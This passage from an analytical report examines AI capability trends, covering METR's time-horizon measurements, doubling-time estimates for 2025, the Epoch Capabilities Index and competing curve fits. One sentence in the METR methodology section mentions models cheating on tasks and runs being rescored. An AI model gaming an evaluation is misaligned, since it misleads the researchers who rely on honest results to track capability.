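z″ = f′(y)y″ + f″(y)(y′)²

where one dash marks a slope and two dashes a rate of change of slope. The last term can be positive or negative, depending on f, so a straight line in y can bend upwards or downwards in z. In fact, any smooth, steadily rising curve becomes perfectly straight if one takes the inverse of the curve itself as f.

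Suppose an index rises by 2.5 points a quarter for a year and by 5 points a quarter after that. The table converts the index into a time horizon that doubles every 5 points, and into the score on a single test. The test has a difficulty of 140, and 5 points on the index count as one unit of the logistic curve.

| Quarter | Index | Time horizon (minutes) | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 10 | 12% |
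| 1 | 132.5 | 14 | 18% |
| 2 | 135 | 20 | 27% |
| 3 | 137.5 | 28 | 38% |
| 4 | 140 | 40 | 50% |
| 5 | 145 | 80 | 73% |
| 6 | 150 | 160 | 88% |

At quarter 4 the rate doubles on all three scales, from 2.5 to 5 index points a quarter, from 13.9 to 27.7 minutes, and from 12.5 to 25 percentage points. After that, the same progress looks steady, accelerating or slowing, depending on the scale. In the last two quarters the index gains 5 points each time, the horizon gains 40 minutes and then 80, and the test score gains 23 points and then 15.

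The ratio is the same on both scales only if there is no jump at the same moment. Suppose the index jumps from 140 to 150 at quarter 4 and then keeps rising at its old pace of 2.5 points a quarter. This is a pure step change on the index. In minutes, the horizon jumps from 40 to 160 and its growth rate quadruples, from 13.9 to 55.5 minutes a quarter, so the same event is also a trend break.

### Claims about 2025 that hold on any scale

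A claim that progress suddenly became, say, 1.5 times as fast on some date in 2025 can be true on every smooth scale at once. The claim can be checked because two measures of the same ability that differ only by a smooth change of scale must show the speedup on the same date and by the same factor. Dates and delays, such as how many months one developer took to match another's model, also don't depend on the choice of scale, because they require only the order of the models.

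Claims that progress in 2025 was linear, exponential or gradually accelerating are meaningless without a specified scale. So is the claim that AI improved more in 2025 than in 2024, because it compares gains that started from different levels of capability. That claim can still be made about a particular quantity, such as hours of human work.

This division is less clear in real data. The best public model's score rises only in jumps, one for each release that sets a new record. To call one of these jumps a step change, an analyst has to compare it with an extension of the earlier trend, and that extension depends on the scale. The choice of scale makes little difference over a few months, because a short piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight, but over several years it can decide whether a jump counts as a step change, as it did for the *Great Eastern*.

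No one can observe the rate just before and just after a break, because estimating it takes several releases on each side. The longer the period those releases span, the more the curvature of the scale distorts the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one. In the table, the gain in the quarter after the break was 2 times the gain in the quarter before it when measured on the index, 3.4 times in minutes and 1.9 times in test score.

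The scale itself can also create a false break in the data. If test developers switch to a different kind of task at the level the best models have just reached, f has a kink at that level. Lewis suspects that this explains part of the 2024 speed-up.

Choosing a scale in advance makes a claim of gradual acceleration meaningful, but not necessarily testable. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's task results, four growth curves fitted equally well, including a steady exponential and one that keeps speeding up. Their forecasts differed by years. The 95% range for the date when the time horizon reaches 125 years was June 2031 to October 2033 with the steady exponential, and July 2028 to March 2032 with a quadratic curve for the logarithm of the horizon.

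## Time horizons: the length of task that models can finish

METR measured most of the leading models of 2025 on the same tasks, so their time horizons can be compared. The horizons rose rapidly between February and November, doubling in a little under four months on average. The margin of error on each estimate is too wide to tell whether progress sped up or slowed down during that period.

### How METR arrives at a horizon

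METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 of them. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person 30 seconds or less, 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours, and seven are research problems in machine learning that count as eight hours each. Some examples:

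| Time a person needs | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, inferring the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast |

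METR then times people doing the tasks. For the longer tasks it hires professionals, who get the same instructions and tools as the models and earn bonuses for success and speed. The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, whereas the ordinary average would be five. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

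The professionals start each task without knowing its context, which makes them slower. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A two-hour task is therefore one that takes a capable newcomer two hours.

Next, METR connects the model to scaffolding that lets it run commands, and runs it six times, independently, on each task (the 2025 paper used about eight runs). A program marks each run as a success or failure. If a task produces a score, such as how fast a piece of code runs, METR sets a pass mark at roughly human level. Its staff also look for runs in which the model cheated, and rescore them where necessary.

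For each model, METR has a list of successes and failures at tasks of known length. It fits the logistic curve from the previous section to these results, choosing the 50% horizon h and the slope β that make them most probable. The slope determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that a dozen crossword puzzles don't count as a dozen separate skills.

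If β is 1, the odds of success at a task of length t are h divided by t. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes has an 80% chance at a 15-minute task, 67% at a 30-minute task and 20% at a four-hour task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results in the 2025 paper were very close to this, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

A 50% chance of finishing tasks of a given length is an average, and a model's success rate can vary widely from task to task. METR reports this pattern for GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

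In the last step, METR finds the trend by plotting the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. If the line rises by b doublings a day, the doubling time is 1/b days. To estimate the margin of error, Kwa and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples from their data, choosing first among families of tasks, then tasks, then runs. They repeated the calculation for each sample and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the results.

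### The seven-month doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's March 2025 announcement of its paper, reported that models' time horizons had doubled around every seven months over six years. The estimated doubling time was 212 days, with an interval of 171 to 249. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds.

The researchers first measured nine models from 2023 and 2024, using only tasks of a minute or more, and found that the time horizon doubled about every six months. When they kept only the 2024 models, it doubled about every three months. The extrapolation depended too heavily on the starting date to be of much use, so they extended the record back to 2019 by writing the 66 very short tasks, which even the oldest models could attempt. Without the short tasks, the trend since 2023 had a doubling time of 191 days, which Kwa and colleagues considered a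 good match for the 212 days of the longer record.

In the first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) did not rule out a recent speed-up. Both o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay above the long-run trend, though the gap was hard to distinguish from noise. A revised version added o3, whose horizon of 110 minutes was further above that trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). But it also raised the estimated doubling time for 2024 models from 104 days to 143, which weakened the evidence for a speed-up. The researchers had little confidence in the trend for 2024 and 2025 because it rested on only seven frontier models.

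### A new set of tasks and a steeper trend

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original suite. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total to 228. It also moved to different software for running the tests. It then measured 14 models again and recalculated the trend:

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth in a year, new suite |
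|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The doubling time in the first row could hardly have changed much, because METR did not retest the models from before 2023 and used their old horizons in both columns. The doubling times in the other two rows became about a fifth shorter. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* applies a different statistical method to the new data and estimates a doubling time of about 4.3 months, with a range of 3.7 to 5.1, which agrees with METR's 131 days.

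The models were the same in both columns, but the trend became steeper because the new suite lowered the measured horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. The gap between these two models, released two years apart, therefore grew from 5.1 doublings to 6.5.

A horizon can move like this because tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for models. If the new ten-minute tasks are harder for a model than the old ones, its fitted curve reaches 50% at a shorter task length, while easier four-hour tasks move that point to a longer length for a stronger model. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the original ones. The change of software had only a small effect.

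METR considers the new suite an improvement, mainly because it has more long tasks. But METR followed no rigid rule in choosing the tasks, and another reasonable choice would have given a different doubling time. The new figure of 131 days is just inside the old suite's interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval allows for a completely fresh set of tasks. Because the two suites share most of their tasks, the new figure's falling inside it is less reassuring than it would be if the tasks were all new.

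The same announcement says that METR's measurements during 2025 showed a rate of increase "consistent with historical trends". Given the margins of error, this is compatible with the shorter doubling times. On the old suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025. If the horizon had doubled every 212 days, the best model would have reached about 137 minutes by late November. METR measured Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, more than twice as long, but the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the historical pace was still possible.

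### Spring against autumn

The same test of the 2025 gains can be run on each of METR's two suites. The table gives the 50% horizons, in minutes, that METR published in January 2026, with their 95% intervals.

| Model | Release in 2025 | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 16 April | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
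| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The doubling time between two models is the number of days between their releases divided by the number of times the horizon doubled. On the new suite, the horizon grew from 60 minutes to 214 in the 164 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5. That is log₂(214/60) = 1.83 doublings, or one every 89 days. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by 0.58 doublings in 109 days, or one every 188 days. Taken at face value, progress slowed to about half its earlier rate in the autumn.

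The old suite gives the opposite result:

| Period | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| February to August | 126 days | 89 days |
| August to November | 102 days | 188 days |
| February to November | 115 days | 113 days |

The two suites agree almost exactly about the nine months as a whole, and disagree about whether the pace rose or fell within them. Most of the disagreement comes from GPT-5, whose horizon went up by 55% with the new tasks while that of Opus 4.5 went up by 11%. A higher midpoint makes the first period look faster and the second slower. (The 2 hours and 17 minutes that METR still uses as an example for GPT-5 is the result from the old suite.)

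METR corrected its horizons on 3 March 2026. Its fitting program had included a penalty on steep curves (regularisation), which made every curve a little too flat and overstated the 50% horizons of strong models. According to METR (2026), removing the penalty shortened the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Opus 4.5's horizon fell by 8% to 293 minutes, the figure Lewis uses. The autumn doubling time stays at 188 days if GPT-5's horizon also shrank by 8%, and rises to about 240 days if it did not shrink at all. The correction therefore leaves the apparent slowdown on the new suite in place or makes it larger.

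The uncertainty intervals are far wider than the difference between spring and autumn. To keep up the pace of one doubling every 89 days, Opus 4.5 would have needed a horizon of about 500 minutes. The January estimate was 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. The top of that range would imply an autumn doubling time of 62 days, shorter than in the spring, while the bottom would put Opus 4.5 below GPT-5's 214 minutes.

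Comparing the ends of the intervals exaggerates the uncertainty, because some of the error is shared by all models. They attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises every horizon. This is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their long trend more than the horizon of any single model. METR (2026) puts the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction, and the error in a comparison between models at somewhat less, but still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last. In the January update, the new tasks raised one model's horizon five times as much as another's, so the error is only partly shared.

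Opus 4.5's measured horizon was about 1.5 times GPT-5's. If the error in comparing two models is also a factor of 1.5, the true ratio could be anything from 1 to 2.25, which means anything from no progress to a doubling time of 93 days. The same error matters little over the six years from GPT-2 to o3. The horizon grew from two seconds to 110 minutes in that time, which is nearly 12 doublings, and a factor of 1.5 changes that number by about 5%.

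The doubling time depends as much on the choice of the last model as on the choice of tasks. On 19 November 2025, five days before the release of Opus 4.5, METR published a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the old suite. METR called this an "on-trend improvement" over GPT-5. The doubling time between those two models is about 450 days, compared with 102 days when Opus 4.5 is the end point. On the new suite, METR later estimated a horizon of 6 hours and 34 minutes for GPT-5.2, released on 11 December. Using that model as the end point for the autumn shortens the new suite's doubling time from 188 days to 143.

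The required success rate also matters. Over the long run, 80% horizons have doubled about as fast as 50% horizons, but the two diverged in the autumn of 2025. On the old suite, Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was twice as long as GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was no longer, at 27 minutes. It had improved on hard tasks without becoming more reliable on easier ones, so even the faster growth seen on the old suite that autumn disappears at the 80% success rate.

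### Greenblatt's reading in August 2025

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the year's progress in August 2025, shortly after the release of GPT-5. At the start of the year, Greenblatt had thought it plausible that much larger reinforcement learning runs would bring very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by that summer, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Greenblatt estimated that the time horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 historically, and concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before but without very large jumps.

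Greenblatt also thought the data fitted a single bump at o3, followed by a return to nearly the old pace. That would make o3 a step change rather than a trend break, and it is the best candidate for one in METR's data for 2025. On the new suite, it doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon in 51 days. The long-run trend is a doubling every seven months, so by AI Impacts' method o3 was about five months early on the new suite and three and a half months early on the old one. But whether o3 was a step depends on whether progress had already sped up before it. Measured against the 104-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues first found for the models of 2024, o3 was less than two months early on either suite.

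The later releases count somewhat against a single bump. Greenblatt had only the old suite, on which the doubling time from o3 to GPT-5 was 204 days, almost exactly the historical pace of seven months. From o3 to Opus 4.5, the doubling time was 137 days on the old suite and 158 days on the new one. Both are shorter than seven months, though their margins of error include that figure.

Greenblatt expected a doubling time of around 170 days for the next two years. Starting from GPT-5, this implies a horizon of 334 minutes on the new task suite by the release of Opus 4.5, close to the 320 minutes METR measured. On the old suite, it implies 215 minutes, well below the 289 METR measured.

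### Too few tasks for short periods

Critics object that each model's estimated time horizon depends on too few tasks. The tasks that affect the estimate most are those the model might either pass or fail. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original suite, the range in which most of the year's record horizons fell. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed nearly 60% of its runs at tasks of one to two hours and none at tasks of two to four hours. Its estimated horizon of 59 minutes is a compromise, because a smooth curve cannot stay at 60% and then drop straight to zero.

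The fitted curve also uses the results from all the other tasks, so a horizon never depends on those 14 alone. This helps only if the curve has the right shape. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the shape with METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time task length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, then predicted results for families of tasks left out of the fit. Their predictions beat those of a strong version of METR's method on all 12 measures they used.

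Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. A model that goes from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore advanced much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, though both gains are tenfold. This matters little for comparing spring with autumn 2025, because that year's record horizons were already longer than 30 minutes. It matters more for 2024, when the leading models passed through that range, but even there the effect on METR's chart is small. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to minutes, the chart looked almost identical to METR's.

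Running each task more times would do little to reduce the noise. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if every run were an independent draw with the probability that the curve predicts. A model's second attempt at a task mostly repeats the outcome of its first, so six runs of one task provide much less information than runs of six different tasks.

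The lengths of the tasks are also uncertain. METR's analysis of human completion times suggests that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably there partly because someone overestimated their length, which would exaggerate the horizons of the strongest models. METR found no substantial effect of this kind on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, the last model in the comparison, so the bias would begin with that model and make progress in the autumn look faster than it was.

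The margin of error also grows as models approach the limits of the suite, because METR can put an upper bound on a model's horizon only if some tasks are long enough for the model to fail. The old suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. The new suite has 31, which brought the ratio down to 2.3. By February 2026, when Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours, the new suite was also running short of tasks that the model would fail. A single attempt at a 30-hour task takes a professional most of a working week, and METR has human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks.

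## The composite index and the curves that fit it

METR's estimates for 2025 are uncertain largely because each one depends on a small number of long tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses far more results, from tests in many fields, so it might show more clearly whether the pace of progress changed. Epoch AI has published three analyses of the index's trend, in December 2025, April 2026 and September 2026.

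### One score from many tests

Most models have been evaluated on different benchmarks. One from 2023 may have scores on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, and one from 2026 on GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath. Models with scores on both benchmarks in a pair show how much harder one is than the other, and enough of these overlaps connect models that have no benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues call this stitching the benchmarks together. They use the logistic curve described earlier, which gives each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness.

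The steepness of a benchmark's curve matters as much as its difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. ARC-AGI separates models near 145 sharply, but a model needs to gain only 13 index points to go from 20% to 80%. The same rise on WeirdML takes 35 points, so WeirdML stays informative over a much wider range of capability.

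In the version of the index behind all three analyses, Epoch AI looked for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that made the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula, which adds a small penalty on extreme values. The result is a raw capability C for each model, and two anchors turn it into an index score:

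ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

The anchors fix the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June 2024, and GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, at 20 points. This works out to 17.7 points a year, however much the models really improved. Epoch AI therefore warns that a slope in points is informative only when compared with the slope for another period.

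Epoch AI estimated the margin of error with a bootstrap. As METR does for time horizons, it recalculated every score for hundreds of random samples of its data, and the 90% interval contains the middle 90% of the results. The two anchor models have no interval because their scores are fixed at 130 and 150 in every recalculation. The intervals get wider far from the anchors: GPT-5.2 Pro scores 155.1 (153.0 to 157.2), Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8), and GPT-4 scores 126.2 (120.8 to 130.1).

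A single score makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and they do. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different fields and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same field, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically. A specialised model can still score low despite excelling at its speciality. Scores also shift a little whenever Epoch AI adds data and refits the index. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in December 2025 and 153.1 in September 2026.

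Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents a version that estimates a probability distribution for each score, to give better-justified margins of error. A weakness of this version is that the index depends on how Epoch AI treats perfect test scores, as Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. A logistic curve never reaches 100%, so Epoch AI replaces perfect scores with 99.9%. If it had chosen 99.99%, the same result would imply a model a third further above the difficulty of the test.

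### December 2025: a bend in April 2024

For its first analysis, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record score on release. It fitted two straight lines that met to these records, trying 5,000 dates for the meeting point. The lines fitted best when they met on 8 April 2024. Before that date the record rose by 8.3 points a year, and afterwards by 15.5, which is 1.85 times as fast.

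Two lines can always fit at least as well as one, so the comparison has to penalise the extra parameters. Epoch AI used two standard scores that do this, the AIC and the BIC, on which lower is better. The AIC was 48.8 for the single line and 43.6 for the bent one. The difference converts into a ratio of evidence:

exp((48.8 − 43.6) / 2) = 13.5

The BIC, which penalises parameters more heavily, gives a ratio of 5.7. Both ratios favour the bend, but 17 points are very few for such a test, and the usual small-sample correction would reduce the AIC ratio from 13.5 to about 4. When Epoch AI resampled the records 2,000 times, the bent line scored better on the AIC in 90% of the samples and on the BIC in about 80%.

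The size and date of the speed-up are much less certain than its existence. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes is 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, just after that interval ends, but the method can't really show that progress sped up before reasoning models existed.

One reason is that the two lines had to meet, so the fit could not represent a jump. It could only approximate a jump in September by bending earlier. For example, the two separate lines that Epoch AI published in September 2026 are 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024, but they would cross in early February if extended backwards.

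The date given to a single record can also shift the bend. The December data list Gemini 1.5 Pro once, with a score of 132.3 and a date of 24 May 2024, which makes it one of the 17 records. The September 2026 data separate the May version, which scores 127.2, from a version released on 24 September 2024, which scores 132.7. Placing such a high score four months early tends to pull the bend towards the spring.

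Epoch AI also estimated the break in METR's time horizons and found a 40% speed-up in October 2024. But it compared the bent line only with a straight one and did not try a curve that steepens gradually.

### April 2026: eight curves on four measures

In the second analysis, Epoch AI fitted eight such curves. The table lists them from the slowest implied growth to the fastest, with time t in years. The last column gives the number of fitted parameters.

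| Curve | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | y = a + bt | 2 |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | 4 |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two with a break, whichever has the lower BIC | 2 or more |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | 3 |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | 3 |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ | 4 |
| Exponential | y = a + b exp(ct) | 3 |
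| Hyperbola | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) | 3 |

It applied them to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from results on individual questions ranging from school competitions to FrontierMath, and a similar index built from WeirdML.

A curve with more parameters will usually fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured how far the curve's predictions missed the later scores. Then it added the next model and repeated the process. The main measure, which Epoch AI had chosen in advance, was the root mean square error over the following six months. If a curve misses one model by 1 point and another by 3, for example, the error is √((1 + 9) / 2), or 2.2 points.

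The reasoning split performed best overall on the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. Its two lines show a one-off jump for reasoning models and a rate of progress roughly two to three times as high as for other models. The result held when Epoch AI used all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead of only the record-setting models, and when it corrected for the growing frequency of releases.

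The split had an advantage over the other curves, because the researchers already knew in 2026 that reasoning models were a promising place to divide the data, while the piecewise line's break had to be estimated from the scores. The three measures are also not independent, because they cover many of the same models. Several curves that speed up gradually also did well on each measure, so the comparison is much better evidence for a speed-up than for any particular shape.

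WeirdML was the exception. A single straight line predicted its scores best, so progress on this kind of task may not have sped up. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each problem and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at work under such constraints. But Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the first reasoning models, so a real speed-up could easily have gone unnoticed.

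### September 2026: two lines and a jump

In the third analysis, Epoch AI dropped the other curves and used newer data to fit separate lines to non-reasoning and reasoning models. The line for the ten non-reasoning models that set a record for their kind, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by 6 points a year. The line for 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rises by 14 points a year. All 13 are within about 2 points of that line.

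The published values of the two lines make it possible to calculate how large the jump was. On 12 September 2024 the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6. The gap is 4.7 points, and the non-reasoning line was rising by 6.4 points a year:

4.7 / 6.4 = 0.73 years, or about nine months

By the definitions used so far, this is a step change followed by a trend break, and over time the break mattered more. On 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, the reasoning line was 14.4 points above where the older line would have been. The initial jump accounts for 4.7 of those points and the steeper slope for the other 9.7.

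The nine-month figure depends heavily on the earlier rate, and the non-reasoning models did not improve evenly. Their highest score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points in less than 11 months, ending with GPT-4.5. At the later pace of 11.3 points a year, a gap of 4.7 points equals five months of progress. Error in GPT-4's score, whose interval is more than 9 points wide, may explain part of the slow first year.

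### The pace within 2025

The same data can show whether progress sped up again during 2025. The table compares the year's records with the reasoning line and its 90% band, the range in which Epoch AI expects nine out of ten new record-setters to fall.

| Model | Release in 2025 | Score | Line | 90% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March | 144.6 | 145.1 | 142.1–148.3 |
| o3 | 16 April | 147.1 | 145.7 | 142.8–148.9 |
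| o3-pro | 10 June | 147.5 | 147.8 | 145.1–151.1 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 150.0 | 150.1 | 147.4–153.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October | 150.3 | 152.4 | 149.8–156.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November | 153.1 | 154.1 | 151.4–157.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December | 155.1 | 155.0 | 152.3–158.9 |

All seven are inside the band. The best candidate for a step change in METR's data, o3, is only 1.4 points above the line. GPT-5 Pro was about 2 points below the line, which makes the two releases at the end of the year look like a leap by comparison. Much of their gain over GPT-5 Pro made up for that shortfall.

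The raw gains were nevertheless larger in the second half of the year. The record on 1 January was 142.7, set by o1. By the end of June, o3-pro had raised it by 4.8 points to 147.5, a rate of about 10 points a year. By the end of December, it had risen another 7.6 points to 155.1, a rate of about 15 points a year.

This difference is too small to be meaningful. The two halves would be equal if the midyear record were 148.9, 1.4 points higher than o3-pro's estimated score. The intervals in this part of the index are about 2 points either way, and o3-pro's extends to 151.3. The result also depends on where the year is divided. If the split is at GPT-5's release in August instead of the end of June, the rate is 12.3 points a year before it and 12.7 after.

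An older version of the index reverses the order, with gains of about 13 points a year in the first half of 2025 and 10 in the second. In that version, which uses Epoch AI's December 2025 data, o3-pro scored 148.8 and the year ended with Gemini 3 Pro on 154.0, because GPT-5.2 Pro did not yet have a score. METR's old and new task suites also give opposite orders for spring and autumn.

The index counts against a lasting doubling of the pace in the middle of 2025, but it can't rule out a smaller speed-up. If the rate had doubled on 1 July, from 14 points a year to 28, the December record would have been about 161, above the band's upper limit of 158.9. If it had risen by half, to 21 points a year, the record would have been about 158, which is still inside the band.

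### The S-curve hypothesis

All of Epoch AI's smooth curves show progress at a steady or increasing pace. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) proposes that progress is about to level off. The paper fits S-curves, which start slowly, rise steeply and then flatten, to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

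Their simplest version is a single logistic curve fitted to the horizons in minutes. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, is 6 June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its final height at that point. METR's horizons were about 91 minutes for o3 in April and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July, so the curve should level off at around 200 minutes.

A plateau near 200 minutes is no longer credible, because later models soon passed that level. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on METR's newer tasks.

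The paper's main proposal has two components, and it is harder to dismiss:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base component covers everything except reasoning, such as model size and data quality. The reasoning component is zero for models that do not reason. Each component follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights. Ge and colleagues multiply the two because reasoning training needs a strong base model and makes that model much more useful.

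When several successive S-curves are multiplied together, the result can look like a single exponential. Each S-curve grows exponentially early on, and when the first flattens, the next is still rising and keeps the product growing. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then at a gradually falling percentage rate, and finally reaches a plateau.

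In that simplified version, the percentage growth rate can never rise, because the logarithm of a logistic curve always bends downwards, so it could not have produced the speed-up of 2024. The fitted version can produce a speed-up because it adds the reasoning component to 1, and that component barely matters until it becomes large.

When Ge and colleagues fitted the two-component model to METR's results, the base component had its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning component on 6 June 2026. The forecast is close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Results from models released before then therefore provide little evidence for one forecast over the other, but they have exceeded both. If the time horizon doubled every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes, it would reach about 210 minutes in early February 2026. Opus 4.6, released that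 month, had a horizon more than three times as long. The switch to METR's newer tasks is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The predicted plateau is hard to check with time horizons, since METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. On the ECI, progress at first seemed to pause. Fable 5's record of 162.5 stood from June until at least the end of August 2026, by which time the reasoning line had reached 165. Lee then reported a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The line reaches 166 in late September, and the 90% band includes that score at any date from late May to late December. Refitting had meanwhile raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 161.1 to 162, so the comparison is accurate only to about a point. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that two newer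 models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now top the index.

These scores show no plateau so far, but they don't exclude one. The reasoning component would be at half its final size at its inflection point in June 2026, so if the base component had nearly stopped growing, the horizon could still roughly double. GPT-6 Astra is only 3.5 points above Fable 5, less than the 5 or so points that a doubling corresponded to at the index's launch. Ge and colleagues also predict a plateau only if there is no further breakthrough as important as reasoning. A defender of the hypothesis could explain continued growth by adding a third component, which makes the general idea very hard to refute.

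### Why METR prefers an exponential

METR chose the time horizon partly because, unlike a percentage score, it has no ceiling. According to Ge and colleagues' summary of METR's case, a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons had an R² of 0.98, and this exponential trend fitted much better than a hyperbola or a linear trend in minutes. METR also tried a logistic curve, but its inflection point was far in the future, so METR saw no sign of an approaching plateau.

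The R² of 0.98 is less decisive than it sounds, because the horizons cover about 12 doublings and even a noticeably bent curve would leave little of the variation unexplained. METR's choice of a logarithmic scale strongly affects which curve fits best. On that scale, an error of half a model's horizon counts equally for every model, so an error of one second for GPT-2, whose horizon is two seconds, counts as much as an error of 81 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

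Ge and colleagues fitted their single S-curve to horizons in minutes, so the last few models determine nearly all of the fit. Its typical error is 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential and 14 for the two-component model. An error of 5 minutes is very small for GPT-5, but it is almost the whole horizon of the original GPT-4. A fit in minutes gives the most weight to the models whose horizons METR knows least precisely, and it can miss the early ones by a huge factor with almost no effect on the typical error. A logarithmic scale is the better choice for a quantity that has grown several thousandfold.

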